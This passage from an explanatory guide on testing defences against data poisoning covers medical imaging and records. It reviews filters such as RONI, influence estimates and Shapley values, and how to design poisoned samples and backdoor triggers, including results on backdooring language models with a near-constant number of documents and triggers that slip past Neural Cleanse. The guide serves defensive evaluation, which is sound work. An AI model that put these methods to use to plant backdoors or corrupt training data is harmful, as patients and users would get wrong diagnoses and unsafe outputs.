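*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) proposes a filter that needs less computation. It trains one model on all the data, uses that model to estimate how likely each recorded label is, removes the items with the least likely labels, and repeats. On a dataset of breast cancer measurements, one of seven tested, poisoning 10% of the training data reduced accuracy from 96% to 93% with random label flips and to 89% with a stronger attack. The filter checks whether a label fits rather than whether an item harms the model, and a backdoored model may well assign a high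 probability to the false label on an image with the trigger.

### Accuracy monitoring in early medical work

In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2015), Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues attacked six learning algorithms on five health care datasets. Some attacks made one diagnosis more likely, while others caused arbitrary errors. The researchers' defence tracked several measures of accuracy and treated unusual changes as a warning sign.

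One of these measures was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is useful when a disease is uncommon. If 90% of X-rays are normal, a model that always reports "normal" is 90% accurate but has a kappa of 0. The defence compared kappa with a threshold and, like RONI, needed trusted data.

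Monitoring of this kind is still a sensible check for availability attacks, but a fall in overall accuracy does not show which data caused it. Later researchers have tried to trace the harm to particular sources or items, and to detect attacks that leave accuracy unchanged.

### Testing all the data from one source together

*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed testing data in groups that share an origin. An attacker can usually reach only some sources, so poisoned items are likely to be concentrated in those. Testing a whole source, rather than each item separately, also makes the combined effect of its items easier to see and requires far fewer training runs.

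When part of the data is trusted, the tester sets that part aside for scoring and groups the rest by source. For each source in turn, the tester trains one model on all the untrusted data and another with that source left out. If the second model is more accurate on the trusted set, the tester removes the source permanently.

In medicine, a source could be a hospital, a scanner or an annotator (a person who labels the images), and the choice of source affects what the test can find. Suppose ten hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 20 annotators each label 500 of them. One annotator flips 250 labels, spread evenly across the hospitals. If the tester groups the images by hospital, only 2.5% of the labels in each group are flipped, and removing any one hospital will barely help. Grouping by annotator puts all the flipped labels in one group, where they make up half the labels. Grouping by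 scanner would be more useful if someone had tampered with one machine's software. A tester can try several groupings, but each needs provenance records that the attacker could not forge.

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated a network of devices and compared their method with calibrated RONI. The table gives the average accuracy of the final model on artificial data with two classes.

| Items per device | Devices compromised | No defence | Testing by source | Calibrated RONI | Trained on sound data only |
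|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 75.4% | 50.6% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% | 93.0% |

Testing data by source usually helped, but with 50 items per device and 10% of devices compromised, it was worse than doing nothing. The researchers suggest that wrongly removing a large group does a lot of damage. The test has no threshold, so it can remove a source over a tiny, chance difference in accuracy, which makes such mistakes more likely. A hospital would do better to calibrate the test as RONI does.

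The size of the trusted set mattered too. In another experiment on the artificial data, the method needed at least 120 trusted items to do better than no defence, and about 280 for near-perfect detection. On images of handwritten digits, 90 were enough for a large improvement.

In these simulations, each device sent either only poisoned data or only sound data. A real hospital under attack might supply 50 poisoned X-rays among 5,000 sound ones, and excluding all the hospital's data could harm the model more than removing the poisoned images would help it.

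Removing a source also makes the training set smaller, which can change accuracy by itself. *TraceGuard* (2026), which tests a filter for models that combine several kinds of data, includes two controls. One discards the same amount of data without using the filter to choose it, and the other removes every poisoned item while keeping all the clean ones. Comparing the filter with these controls shows how much of its benefit comes from choosing the right items and how much more a perfect filter could improve the results.

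### When none of the data can be trusted

If no trusted set exists, the tester has to score the models on data that may also be poisoned. In that case, Baracaldo and colleagues split each source's items at random between training and evaluation data. When they test a source, they leave its items out of the evaluation data for both models so that the source can't influence its own assessment.

They illustrated the problem with logistic regression, a model that in this case predicts one of two outcomes from a single number, x. They generated 200 clean points with x centred on 0. The probability that a point had outcome 1 was 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so the correct dividing line was at x = 0. They then added poisoned points at x = 1 and x = 10, all falsely labelled 0, trained the model on half of all the points and evaluated it on the other half.

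The poisoned points moved the model's dividing line to 2.84. Removing them from the training data moved it back to −0.20, which was almost correct. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation data still contained poisoned points and the better model's predictions didn't match their false labels. Removing those points from the evaluation data as well raised the better model's measured accuracy to 93%.

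The paper lists 10 poisoned points at x = 10 and 20 at x = 1, but gives a total of 240 points, although its listed counts add up to 230. Its percentages fit 20 poisoned points at each position, so the following reconstruction assumes an evaluation set of 100 sound and 20 poisoned points.

| | Trained with the poisoned source | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound points classified correctly | 88 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
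| Points at x = 1 that match their false label | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Points at x = 10 that match their false label | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Accuracy with poison in the evaluation data | 98 of 120 (82%) | 93 of 120 (78%) |
| Accuracy without it | 88 of 100 (88%) | 93 of 100 (93%) |

The paper reports the improvement as 82% to 93%, but those figures come from different evaluation sets. On the same clean points, the reconstructed improvement is from 88% to 93%, which is smaller but still enough to identify the source.

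This version of the method depends on the sources acting independently. If two hospitals supply the same false labels, removing one hospital's data from the evaluation set leaves the other's false labels in it, which makes the first hospital's labels look more accurate. Baracaldo and colleagues left collusion for future work and demonstrated the version without trusted data only in this small simulation.

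In *A Countermeasure Method Using Poisonous Data Against Poisoning Attacks* (2021), Chiba, Sei and colleagues extended the idea by also measuring how much damage a source would do if its data were poisoned, and comparing this with its actual effect. They then removed a share of the source's data based on how suspicious it looked, instead of always removing all of it. With 17% of the training data corrupted, their model was 89% accurate, compared with 83% for the earlier method.

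### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence estimate approximates how a prediction would change if the tester removed one training item and retrained the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the standard formula, which comes from earlier work by Koh and Liang:

influence(z, t) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

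Here z is the training item, t is a test item and n is the number of training items. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong or unsure the model is about an item. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes when the model's parameters change slightly, and the matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the current parameters. A positive result means removing z would increase the loss on t, so z supports the prediction. If t is a trusted X-ray with the correct label, a negative result suggests z is harmful.

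The formula assumes that the loss has a simple bowl shape and that training has reached the bottom. Neural networks generally do not meet these conditions. The estimate can fail when retraining would move the parameters a long way, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning. It can also be inaccurate for groups of items, even with simple models. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) reports that, in tests on logistic regression, ordinary estimates typically understated the effect of removing a group, while a rescaled version came close to the result of retraining.

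Standard estimates can also miss a successful attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd trained a model to distinguish frogs from aeroplanes, using 10,000 photographs and 150 added handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". They then ranked the training images by their estimated influence on the classification of new zeros. A perfect ranking, with the added zeros first, would score 1, and a random one about 0.015. Ordinary influence functions scored 0.029. The model had learned the added zeros so confidently that their loss was very small, so the formula gave them little influence. The best corrected estimate scored 0.977.

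Their full defence looks for predictions that depend on an unusual number of highly influential training items, then removes those items. It works without a trusted set but needs an affected prediction to examine, so a hospital looking for a backdoor would have to test at least one image with the trigger.

Influence may be most useful for narrowing a search. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which tests models that summarise text, the most influential 20% of items contained 87–89% of the poison, and the top 10% contained 71–73%. If the 20% result held for a set of 10,000 X-rays, 250 of them poisoned, a reviewer would have to examine 2,000 images to find about 220 of the poisoned ones. The researchers therefore also filter items by meaning before deciding which to remove.

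### Shapley values and mislabelled chest X-rays

A Shapley value is a way to divide a result fairly among everyone who contributed to it, and it comes from game theory. For training data, imagine adding the items one at a time in every possible order and measuring accuracy after each addition. An item's value is its average effect:

value(z) = average over all orders of [V(earlier items + z) − V(earlier items)]

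V is the accuracy of a model trained on the items in brackets. Averaging matters when items do harm only in combination. The invented example below illustrates this with two poisoned groups, A and B. The baseline model, trained on sound data, is 90% accurate.

| | Each group is enough to do the damage | Both groups are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with A only or B only | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy with A and B | 70% | 70% |
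| Effect of adding A to sound data | −20 points | 0 |
| Effect of removing A from all the data | 0 | +20 points |
| Shapley value of A | −10 points | −10 points |

The Shapley value shows the harm in both cases. Testers will miss it in one case if they only add groups to sound data, and in the other if they only remove groups from the full dataset.

Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *Data valuation for medical imaging using Shapley value*, applied the method to 2,000 X-rays from a large public collection labelled by automatic analysis of radiology reports. They approximated the values because averaging over every ordering of the images was impossible. They also used an existing neural network, without retraining it, to describe each image, and retrained only a logistic regression model. About 41.5% of the images had negative values. Removing the lowest-valued images improved accuracy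 on a separate test set, whereas removing images at random or by leave-one-out ranking had little effect.

Three radiologists then relabelled the 100 lowest-valued images, the 100 highest-valued and 100 chosen at random, and the researchers took the majority opinion.

| | Lowest value | Highest value | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled "pneumonia" | 13 | 22 | 4 |
| Wrongly labelled "no pneumonia" | 52 | 0 | 16 |
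| All mislabelled images | 65 | 22 | 20 |

Most of the low-value images were therefore labelling errors, and nothing in the study suggests that they were attacks. Image quality also mattered. Eight of the 300 images cut off part of the lung, and six of those had negative values.

A high value does not guarantee that a label is correct. The 22 mislabelled images with high values all showed some abnormality, such as a mass, and only 10% of the training images were labelled "pneumonia". Tang and colleagues suggest that these images still helped the model detect disease despite the wrong diagnosis.

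Calculating these values for a whole archive takes a lot of computing power, but there are shortcuts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Care* uses a simpler model that compares each X-ray with its nearest neighbours, and reports that this method can value large collections and find mislabelled images efficiently. Another option is to value hospitals instead of images. Ten hospitals can be combined in 1,024 ways, and *Towards More Efficient Data Valuation in Healthcare Federated Learning Using Ensembling* describes exact calculation at about this scale as very computationally demanding but possible.

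### Harm that these tests miss

Any of these methods can miss a backdoor if the tester scores models only on ordinary images. In the earlier bright-square example, the backdoor changed clean accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, so removing all 250 poisoned X-rays would appear to make almost no difference. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* also measures the attack success rate, using health records. Doing the same with the X-rays would reveal the harm, but a hospital screening real data would not know which trigger to add to its test images.

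Targeted attacks without a trigger cause similar problems. Nelson and colleagues found that RONI could not distinguish ordinary spam from messages designed to block one particular future email, because the quiz set contained nothing like that email. The calibrated version caught only 7% of these messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the email's words correctly, and 25% when the attacker knew them all.

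Sound but unusual data can look harmful. When the calibrated version screened ordinary email that contained no attack, it rejected about 3% of the messages. Its developers warned that it might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam. It could likewise reject the first X-rays of a new disease, especially if they resemble a common condition and the quiz set contains no other cases of the new disease. In *Data analysis with Shapley values for automatic subject selection in Alzheimer's disease*, patients with stable mild cognitive impairment tended to have higher Shapley values if they lacked a genetic variant linked to Alzheimer's. Stable patients who carry the variant are less typical, but their data are just as genuine.

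Harm to a small group may barely change overall accuracy. Suppose a trusted set has 500 X-rays, of which ten show pneumonia in patients under 20. If poisoned data cause the model to miss five of those ten instead of one, the group's false negative rate rises from 10% to 50%, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 percentage points. The data would still pass with the threshold of −1.5 used earlier. *CS-Shapley* values data class by class because overall accuracy makes it hard to tell whether an item helps or harms its own class, which here would be a diagnosis.

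Scoring each patient group separately would reveal the change in this example, but with only ten patients, each additional miss moves the rate by ten percentage points. A hospital may need to collect more trusted X-rays from small groups before it can set a sensible threshold. It also has to protect those X-rays. *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning* (Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker may tamper with the trusted set. If the trusted set contains no patients from a group, the tester should record harm to that group as "unknown", even when overall accuracy has not changed.

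## Choosing and building the malicious samples

A tester can build a ground-truth mask from real records that someone has found to be wrong, from the records that harm the model most, or from sound records that the tester alters, but only the last method gives a mask that is certain.

### Real, altered and influential records

Real bad records are useful because they contain the mistakes that hospitals make, but a tester may not have a complete list of them. In the Shapley value study by Tang and colleagues, radiologists found 65 mislabelled X-rays among the 100 with the lowest values. A tester could count how many of those 65 a filter removes. However, the radiologists looked at only 300 of the 2,000 images, and 20 of the 100 they saw at random were also mislabelled. At that rate, about 340 of the remaining 1,700 images would have wrong labels too, and the tester would count any that the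 filter removed as false alarms.

*SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned data, assumes that the defender has a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned and does not know which of the others are poisoned. That is a realistic starting point for a defender, but scoring the cleaned dataset requires the full list of poisoned examples.

Picking the most harmful records as the malicious samples can make the test circular. Suppose a tester labels the 250 X-rays with the lowest Shapley values as malicious, then tests a filter that ranks images by Shapley value. The filter will find nearly all of them, whether or not anything is wrong with them. Many may be sound, since 35 of the 100 lowest-valued images in Tang and colleagues' study had correct labels. The list would also change if the values were calculated using a different model.

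Testers who alter the records themselves can log every change, which gives them an exact mask of the altered records. The mask shows only what they altered. The other records may contain older mistakes, and some of the alterations may do no harm.

| Source of samples | What the tester knows for certain | How it can distort the score |
|---|---|---|
| Real records found to be bad | Reviewers judged these records to be wrong | Bad records that nobody reviewed count as sound, so a good filter seems to raise false alarms |
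| Records altered by the tester | Which records changed, and how | The changes may be easier to find than a real attacker's |
| Records with the most effect on the model | One measure ranked them highest for one model | A filter that uses a similar measure scores well automatically |

Testers can combine the last two approaches by using influence to choose which clean records to alter. The mask is still exact because it lists the changes they made.

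Alteration can also leave accidental clues. If the altered X-rays are compressed differently from the rest, a filter may detect the compression and miss the trigger. If the originals stay in the training set beside their altered copies, a search for duplicates will find the attack. The tester should replace the originals with the altered copies and process every image, altered or not, with the same software.

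### What the attacker can reach

The threat model comes first because the later choices depend on it. Abtahi and colleagues concentrate on insiders with routine access, whom they consider the most feasible attackers. Their examples include radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document care in electronic records, data analysts and research coordinators. These insiders can add or change data as part of their jobs but cannot access the model's code, the training system or the software that runs the finished model.

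The attacks a person can carry out depend on their job. If radiologists write the labels, a technician may be able to alter an image but not its diagnosis, so the tester should use clean-label poisoning. A clerk who can edit only diagnoses could only flip labels. A research coordinator who assembles the training set might be able to alter images and flip labels.

A backdoor attack also requires someone to add the trigger to a patient's scan once the model is in use. A technician could place a physical marker beside the patient, but adding a faint pattern across the whole image would require access to the file. If nobody in the threat model could add the trigger, the attack being tested could not happen.

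The tester must also decide how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target system. Cinà and colleagues consider this particularly helpful for evaluating defences because it represents the worst case. A less informed attacker may be more realistic, but will usually make the defence look better. An adaptive attack, designed to get past the particular defence, is even harder to stop.

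### The kind of attack

The choice of attack can determine whether a defence appears to work. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Label flipping noticeably reduced performance on ordinary images. Backdoors changed accuracy on clean digits by at most 1.15 percentage points, yet almost always worked when the trigger was present. A defence that monitors accuracy would therefore look useful if tested against label flipping but nearly useless if tested against backdoors.

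It makes sense to start with the attack that the defence claims to stop, then add one that it might miss. Few researchers do this. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only attacks that change the labels. Those attacks are easy to build and usually work, but a false label gives the defence an extra clue. In a hospital with independent radiologists, the attacker may also have no way to change the labels.

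### Which items to alter and what label to give them

Random selection is easy to repeat and represents an attacker who cannot tell which records matter most, but it can make a defence look better than it is. Cinà and colleagues cite work showing that random label flips may do far less damage than carefully chosen ones. The most damaging set of flips is too hard to compute exactly, so attackers use approximations. A tester can try both random and carefully chosen flips, using the random ones as a baseline.

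In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can use only items that already have the target label. If 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays are labelled "pneumonia", an attack with that target can alter at most 1,000 images, so a poisoning rate of 20% would be impossible.

The target label should match the harm in the threat model. Reporting pneumonia as normal could delay treatment, while the opposite error could lead to unnecessary treatment. The two can also differ greatly in difficulty for a filter that examines one diagnosis at a time. Suppose a training set has 9,000 normal X-rays and 1,000 with pneumonia, and the tester changes 250 labels:

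| Change | Size of the target class afterwards | Share of that class with a false label |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia to normal | 9,250 | 2.7% |
| Normal to pneumonia | 1,250 | 20.0% |

The poisoning rate is 2.5% in both cases, but the false labels make up a much larger share of the pneumonia class. Filters often work better when a larger share of the data is poisoned, so testing only labels changed to "pneumonia" could make the defence look more effective than it is.

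*BAPLe++* tries every class as the target and averages the results. This prevents researchers from choosing a favourable target, but an average can hide a diagnosis for which the defence fails. Also reporting the result for each target would reveal such a failure.

### How visible the change is

A bright square is easy to describe and reproduce, and models learn it readily. Testing with one also favours defences that search for a small patch in a fixed place. Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches and rarely used triggers that are hard to see. *BAPLe++* combines a patch with faint noise that changes each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the brightness range.

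Radiologists may notice a change to an image even when its size is limited. If the test depends on human reviewers missing the change, the tester should show radiologists a mixture of altered and unaltered images and count how many they identify correctly. A faint trigger may also disappear when the training software shrinks the images, in which case the attack will fail whether or not the defence works.

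### How many items, and what to compare them with

Poisoning many items makes the attack likely to work, so the defence has something to stop, but it may also make the items easier to detect. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tests a defence for models that handle both images and text. In its main experiments, half of the training data was poisoned. When the rate was lowered to 1%, the defence still detected 97% of inputs with a trigger. At 0.1%, the attack success rate was zero even without the defence.

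In the 0.1% test, the backdoor never formed, so the researchers correctly describe the defence as unnecessary. Reporting only the final attack success rate would make this look like a perfect result for the defence, so testers should always measure the attack without the defence first.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) links the poisoning rate to the threat model. A low rate, typically 5% or less, represents an outsider who can influence only a little of the data. A malicious developer could poison most or all of it, so the researchers also use high rates as stress tests. In a test that models an insider at one hospital, a high rate could still be a useful stress test, but success at that rate would be weak evidence that a defence can find a few dozen altered images.

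Every test also needs a control model, trained in the same way on the original, unpoisoned data. Testing this model on images with the trigger added shows how often it makes the attacker's chosen error without having been poisoned. Running the defence on the original data shows how many sound items it removes and how much it lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Leaving out this second comparison makes aggressive filters look better than they are, and Abad and colleagues found that researchers often reported too little about it.

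### A backdoor made from missing values

*Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (2022) is a useful early example of a test on health records. Its models used data from patients' first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they would die in hospital. The records came from MIMIC-III, a large public collection.

The researchers arranged each stay as a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, giving 816 cells. On average, 57% of the cells were empty because nobody had taken the measurement. The software filled the gaps with an earlier value or a standard one, and gave the model a record of which cells held real measurements. The trigger was a particular pattern of filled and empty cells. To make the pattern look natural, the researchers used a program trained on the gaps in real records.

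The experiments replaced between 0% and 5% of the training records with altered ones whose recorded outcomes were reversed. The "false alarm" version changed survival to death, and the "missing detection" version changed death to survival. The experiments covered four kinds of model. Each experiment was run ten times, with a new trigger and a new random selection of records each time, to reduce the chance that one unusually effective trigger would determine the result.

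The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a model finds the deaths without raising too many false alarms. It runs from 0 to 1, and guessing would score about 0.115 on the test set. Poisoning 2% of the records lowered the score by as much as 0.45 on records with the trigger, but by only about 0.01 on average on clean records. The attack reached a 98% success rate against one linear model with 0.4% of the training data poisoned, whereas an earlier attack that added noise to the measurements needed 3%.

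The "missing detection" version shows why a tester should compare the number of altered records with the size of the class they come from. Only 13.5% of the patients in the training data had died, so poisoning 5% of all records turned more than a third of the deaths into survivals. Performance on clean records also fell, and an accuracy monitor might detect that loss without detecting the trigger.

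The researchers also tried to restrict the attack to patients weighing over 80 kg. At first, the trigger affected lighter patients too. The attack became more selective when they added the trigger to some lighter patients' records and left their outcomes correct. These correctly labelled records are part of the attack, so they belong in the ground-truth mask. If the mask listed only the records with false outcomes, a filter that also removed the correctly labelled ones would appear to make mistakes.

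This design tests whether a defence examines which values are missing as well as the measurements. A check for impossible blood pressures would be unlikely to find the trigger. The test works only if the model uses information about which values are missing. Otherwise, the attack may fail and make any defence look successful.

The evidence that people would overlook the altered records is weaker, because clinicians did not inspect them. The generated patterns did resemble real ones in numerical comparisons. For example, 45% of the comparisons between real and generated patterns scored above the median similarity for comparisons between real patterns, which is close to half.

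### FIBA and triggers spread across an image

*FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a backdoor for several kinds of medical image. A computer can describe an image as a combination of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine detail. FIBA uses an unrelated photograph as the trigger and slightly changes the strength of the broad patterns, but does not move them, so the outlines of organs and tumours stay in place.

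The researchers compared FIBA with other attacks, including a visible white patch, on three tasks.

| Task | Data | Poisoned share | Intended error | FIBA success | White patch success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify skin lesions | 25,331 images | 10% | Any lesion reported as actinic keratosis | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Outline kidney tumours | CT scans of 210 cases | 30% | Tumour marked as healthy kidney | 71.4% | 59.0% |
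| Find artefacts in endoscopy video | 2,147 frames | 20% | Artefact reported as an instrument | 16.6% | 10.5% |

The success rates are shares of images for skin lesions, shares of tumour pixels for tumours, and shares of the boxes drawn around artefacts for endoscopy. The two triggers had almost equal success rates on skin lesions, but FIBA did better on the tasks that required locating something in the image.

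FIBA tests whether a defence works when there is no small, fixed trigger to find. Two of the defences that Feng and colleagues tried would have seemed to work if tested only with the white patch. Neural Cleanse searches for a small, fixed trigger and flags any model with a suspicion score above 2. The model with the patch scored 2.56, while the one with FIBA scored 1.26 and was not flagged. The other defence removes parts of the network that respond little to clean images. Removing 40% of the units in the layer it examined cut the patch's success rate to below 10%, but FIBA still succeeded more than 90% of the time after the researchers had removed 80%.

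Making the trigger stronger made the attack more successful but also easier to see. On the kidney scans, raising the blending strength from 0.1 to 0.4 increased success from 58.8% to 78.2%. Abnormal shading appeared above 0.2, so the researchers chose 0.2. A tester who used 0.4 would have a more effective attack, but its trigger would be noticeable.

The results lack an important control because Feng and colleagues give no attack success rate for the clean models, which would sometimes mark tumour as healthy kidney anyway. One rival attack had a success rate of 21.7% on the kidney scans but barely changed how well the model outlined tumours, so much of that 21.7% may be ordinary error.

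FIBA also assumes an attacker who controls the training process, unlike a hospital insider. This attacker can add decoys, which are correctly labelled images mixed with photographs other than the trigger. Those other photographs set off the backdoor 83% of the time when training included no decoys, and 7% of the time when it did. In the skin lesion experiment, decoys made up 10% of the training images, on top of the 10% that were poisoned, so the attacker controlled a fifth of the images. An attacker could have this much control if a hospital outsourced training, but the hospital might then never get to filter the poisoned images. A tester can still use FIBA's images to test a data filter, provided the report states that the original attacker had more control than an insider would.

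Both designs are several years old, and a defence that stops them may still fail against newer attacks. *BAPLe++*, from November 2026, tests backdoors in medical foundation models that developers adapt with only 32 images per class. Its poisoning rate is 5%, and if that rate applies to the small training set, about three of the 64 training images in a two-class task would be poisoned.

### A rate or a fixed number

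A 5% poisoning rate means three images in a dataset of 60 but 50,000 in a dataset of one million. The difference matters most when a tester compares datasets of different sizes, because the attacker's task may depend on the number of poisoned items, while the defender's workload depends on the rate.

The strongest evidence for counting items comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model usually received about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, so larger models received more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran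 each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The attack's effect was measured with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, no attack succeeded. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the effect stayed much the same even when their share of the text was more than twenty times smaller.

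Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained existing models further. In one experiment, they taught a model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, but the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This is the clearest support for a fixed count of poisoned examples, because they varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately.

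Although the number of poisoned examples needed was near-constant, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor when each training batch contained many. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers studied only simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that companies normally add. The experiments also used text, so they cannot establish how many X-rays an attacker would need.

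For attacks that make a model worse in general, the rate is probably more informative. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with different poisoning rates and measured their performance on clean text. The loss of quality roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoning rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. A simple mathematical model would give a = 2, so doubling a small rate would make the damage four times as great. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. A tester therefore cannot safely predict the damage at one rate from the damage at another without running both.

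The choice also affects how much sound data a filter appears to waste. Suppose a filter removes the most suspicious 5% of images and catches all 250 poisoned ones. It also discards 250 sound images if the set contains 10,000, and 49,750 if it contains a million. The attack success rate might be equally low in both cases, but the hospital with the larger set would lose far more useful data.

For a backdoor, a good design varies the number of poisoned items in a dataset of fixed size, then varies the size of the dataset while keeping the number of poisoned items fixed. For a general attack on accuracy, the tester should vary the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned. For an attack on one group of patients, the share of that group's labels that is poisoned matters more than the share poisoned across the whole archive.

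### Are 100 to 500 samples always enough?

Abtahi and colleagues' range of 100 to 500 poisoned samples, regardless of dataset size, is a reasonable starting point for a test, but the evidence does not support it as a general rule for medicine.

Their summary table matches each kind of model with a medical use, although many of the experiments behind it were not medical. The row on clinical documentation and diagnosis relies on standard language datasets. The row on radiology and pathology uses some medical images and variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, which contain everyday pictures. The row on hospitals training a model together describes a simulation. The entry for vision transformers, a type of image model introduced in 2020, cites a paper from 2018, although the table also refers to further studies in a supplement.

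In Souly and colleagues' study, which is among the sources, 100 documents were not enough, so its results do not fit the lower end of the 100 to 500 range. *BAPLe++* may show that fewer can be enough, since it used only a few poisoned images in a very small training set. The range could still be typical for some systems, but these results suggest that the number depends on the model, the trigger and the training method.

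Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in five of their eight hypothetical scenarios as medium and in the other three as low. Some scenarios assume more than 500 poisoned items, such as 500 to 1,000 altered transplant records or 1,000 to 2,000 samples used to poison a commercial foundation model. These are planning assumptions that nobody has tested in a working hospital.

In one scenario, an insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a set of a million, and a pneumonia model begins to miss disease in certain demographic groups. This scenario goes especially far beyond the evidence, because the count comes mainly from research on backdoors with artificial triggers. Without such a trigger, correctly labelled images from the same groups would contradict the false labels. A different attack that combined group membership with an artificial trigger might need fewer images.

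Abtahi was more cautious in the interview with Karolinska Institutet, saying that 100 to 500 samples can be enough "in some settings" and that success "can depend more on" the number of malicious samples than on their share of the training data. A tester can use this range to choose how many samples to try, then measure whether the attack works on the model being tested.

### A specification sheet for one test

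The following sheet describes a hypothetical test of a filter for chest X-rays. The tester should complete the sheet before running the defence, so that nobody can adjust the attack to suit the results.

| Decision | Entry | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A filter that removes poisoned X-rays before training | The test does not cover repairs to a finished model |
| Threat model | A research coordinator can edit images and labels but cannot reach the training code. A technician working with the coordinator can place a marker beside a patient | Two insiders must cooperate, which is less likely than one acting alone |
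| Kind of attack | Backdoor with false labels | The false labels may make detection easier |
| Data | 10,000 training X-rays, 2,000 of them with pneumonia, and 1,000 test X-rays, 500 with pneumonia. No patient appears in both sets | The test set is too small to judge rare groups of patients |
| Items to alter | Pneumonia X-rays chosen at random, no more than one per patient. Altered images replace the originals | A better-informed attacker might choose more effective images |
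| Target label | "Normal" | The test measures missed disease and not false alarms |
| Visibility | A small bright square in one corner, similar to a film marker | Success would not show that the filter can find faint triggers |
| Number of items | 100, 250 and 500, which is 1%, 2.5% and 5% of the training set, or 5%, 12.5% and 25% of its pneumonia images | The highest number may also reduce accuracy on clean images |
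| Unpoisoned control | The original 10,000 X-rays, with and without the filter | Reveals ordinary errors and the filter's cost when there is no attack |
| Label control | 250 pneumonia X-rays relabelled "normal" without the square | Separates the effect of false labels from that of the trigger |
| Repeats | Five random selections for each number and for the label control, and five training runs of the unpoisoned control. The tester trains with and without the filter each time, making 50 training runs | Reveals how much the result depends on chance |
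| Check on the attack | Without the filter, the success rate must be at least 50 percentage points above the unpoisoned control. Otherwise, the tester records "attack failed" | Prevents the filter from getting credit for an attack that never worked |
| Ground-truth mask | A list of every altered image and the change made to it. As in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, a test on small chest X-rays, only the scoring program receives the list | The filter cannot use the answers |

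## Running and scoring a test on chest X-rays

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (September 2026), Suresh Tamang tested two well-known backdoor detectors, separately and combined, on small chest X-rays and everyday photographs. The combination worked almost perfectly on the X-rays. On the photographs, it did little better than chance at the highest poisoning rate, and one of the detectors sometimes raised false alarms when there was no poison. The study reports enough counts for readers to work out much of what went wrong.

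### The experiment

The X-rays came from PneumoniaMNIST, a public collection with 4,708 training images of only 28 by 28 pixels. Of these, 1,214 (25.8%) have the label "normal" and the rest "pneumonia". The photographs came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes of equal size. The attack added a small bright square to some images and changed their labels to a single target class, which for the X-rays was "normal". Each run followed the same steps:

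1. Poison a chosen share of the training images and save the ground-truth mask.
2. Train a small neural network on the result for ten epochs.
3. Measure clean accuracy and the attack success rate on separate test images.
4. Run both detectors on the training images and combine their results.
5. Give the mask to the scoring program, which compares it with the images the detectors picked out.

The detectors can use the trained network and all the training data, but have no information about the mask, trigger, target class or poisoning rate. Unlike RONI, they don't need a trusted set.

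Tamang used poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, plus a control with no poisoned images. Training a network involves random choices, such as its starting parameters. A number called a seed fixes those choices so that someone else can repeat the run. Tamang used five seeds for each of the four rates on each of two datasets, making 40 runs.

### Spectral signatures

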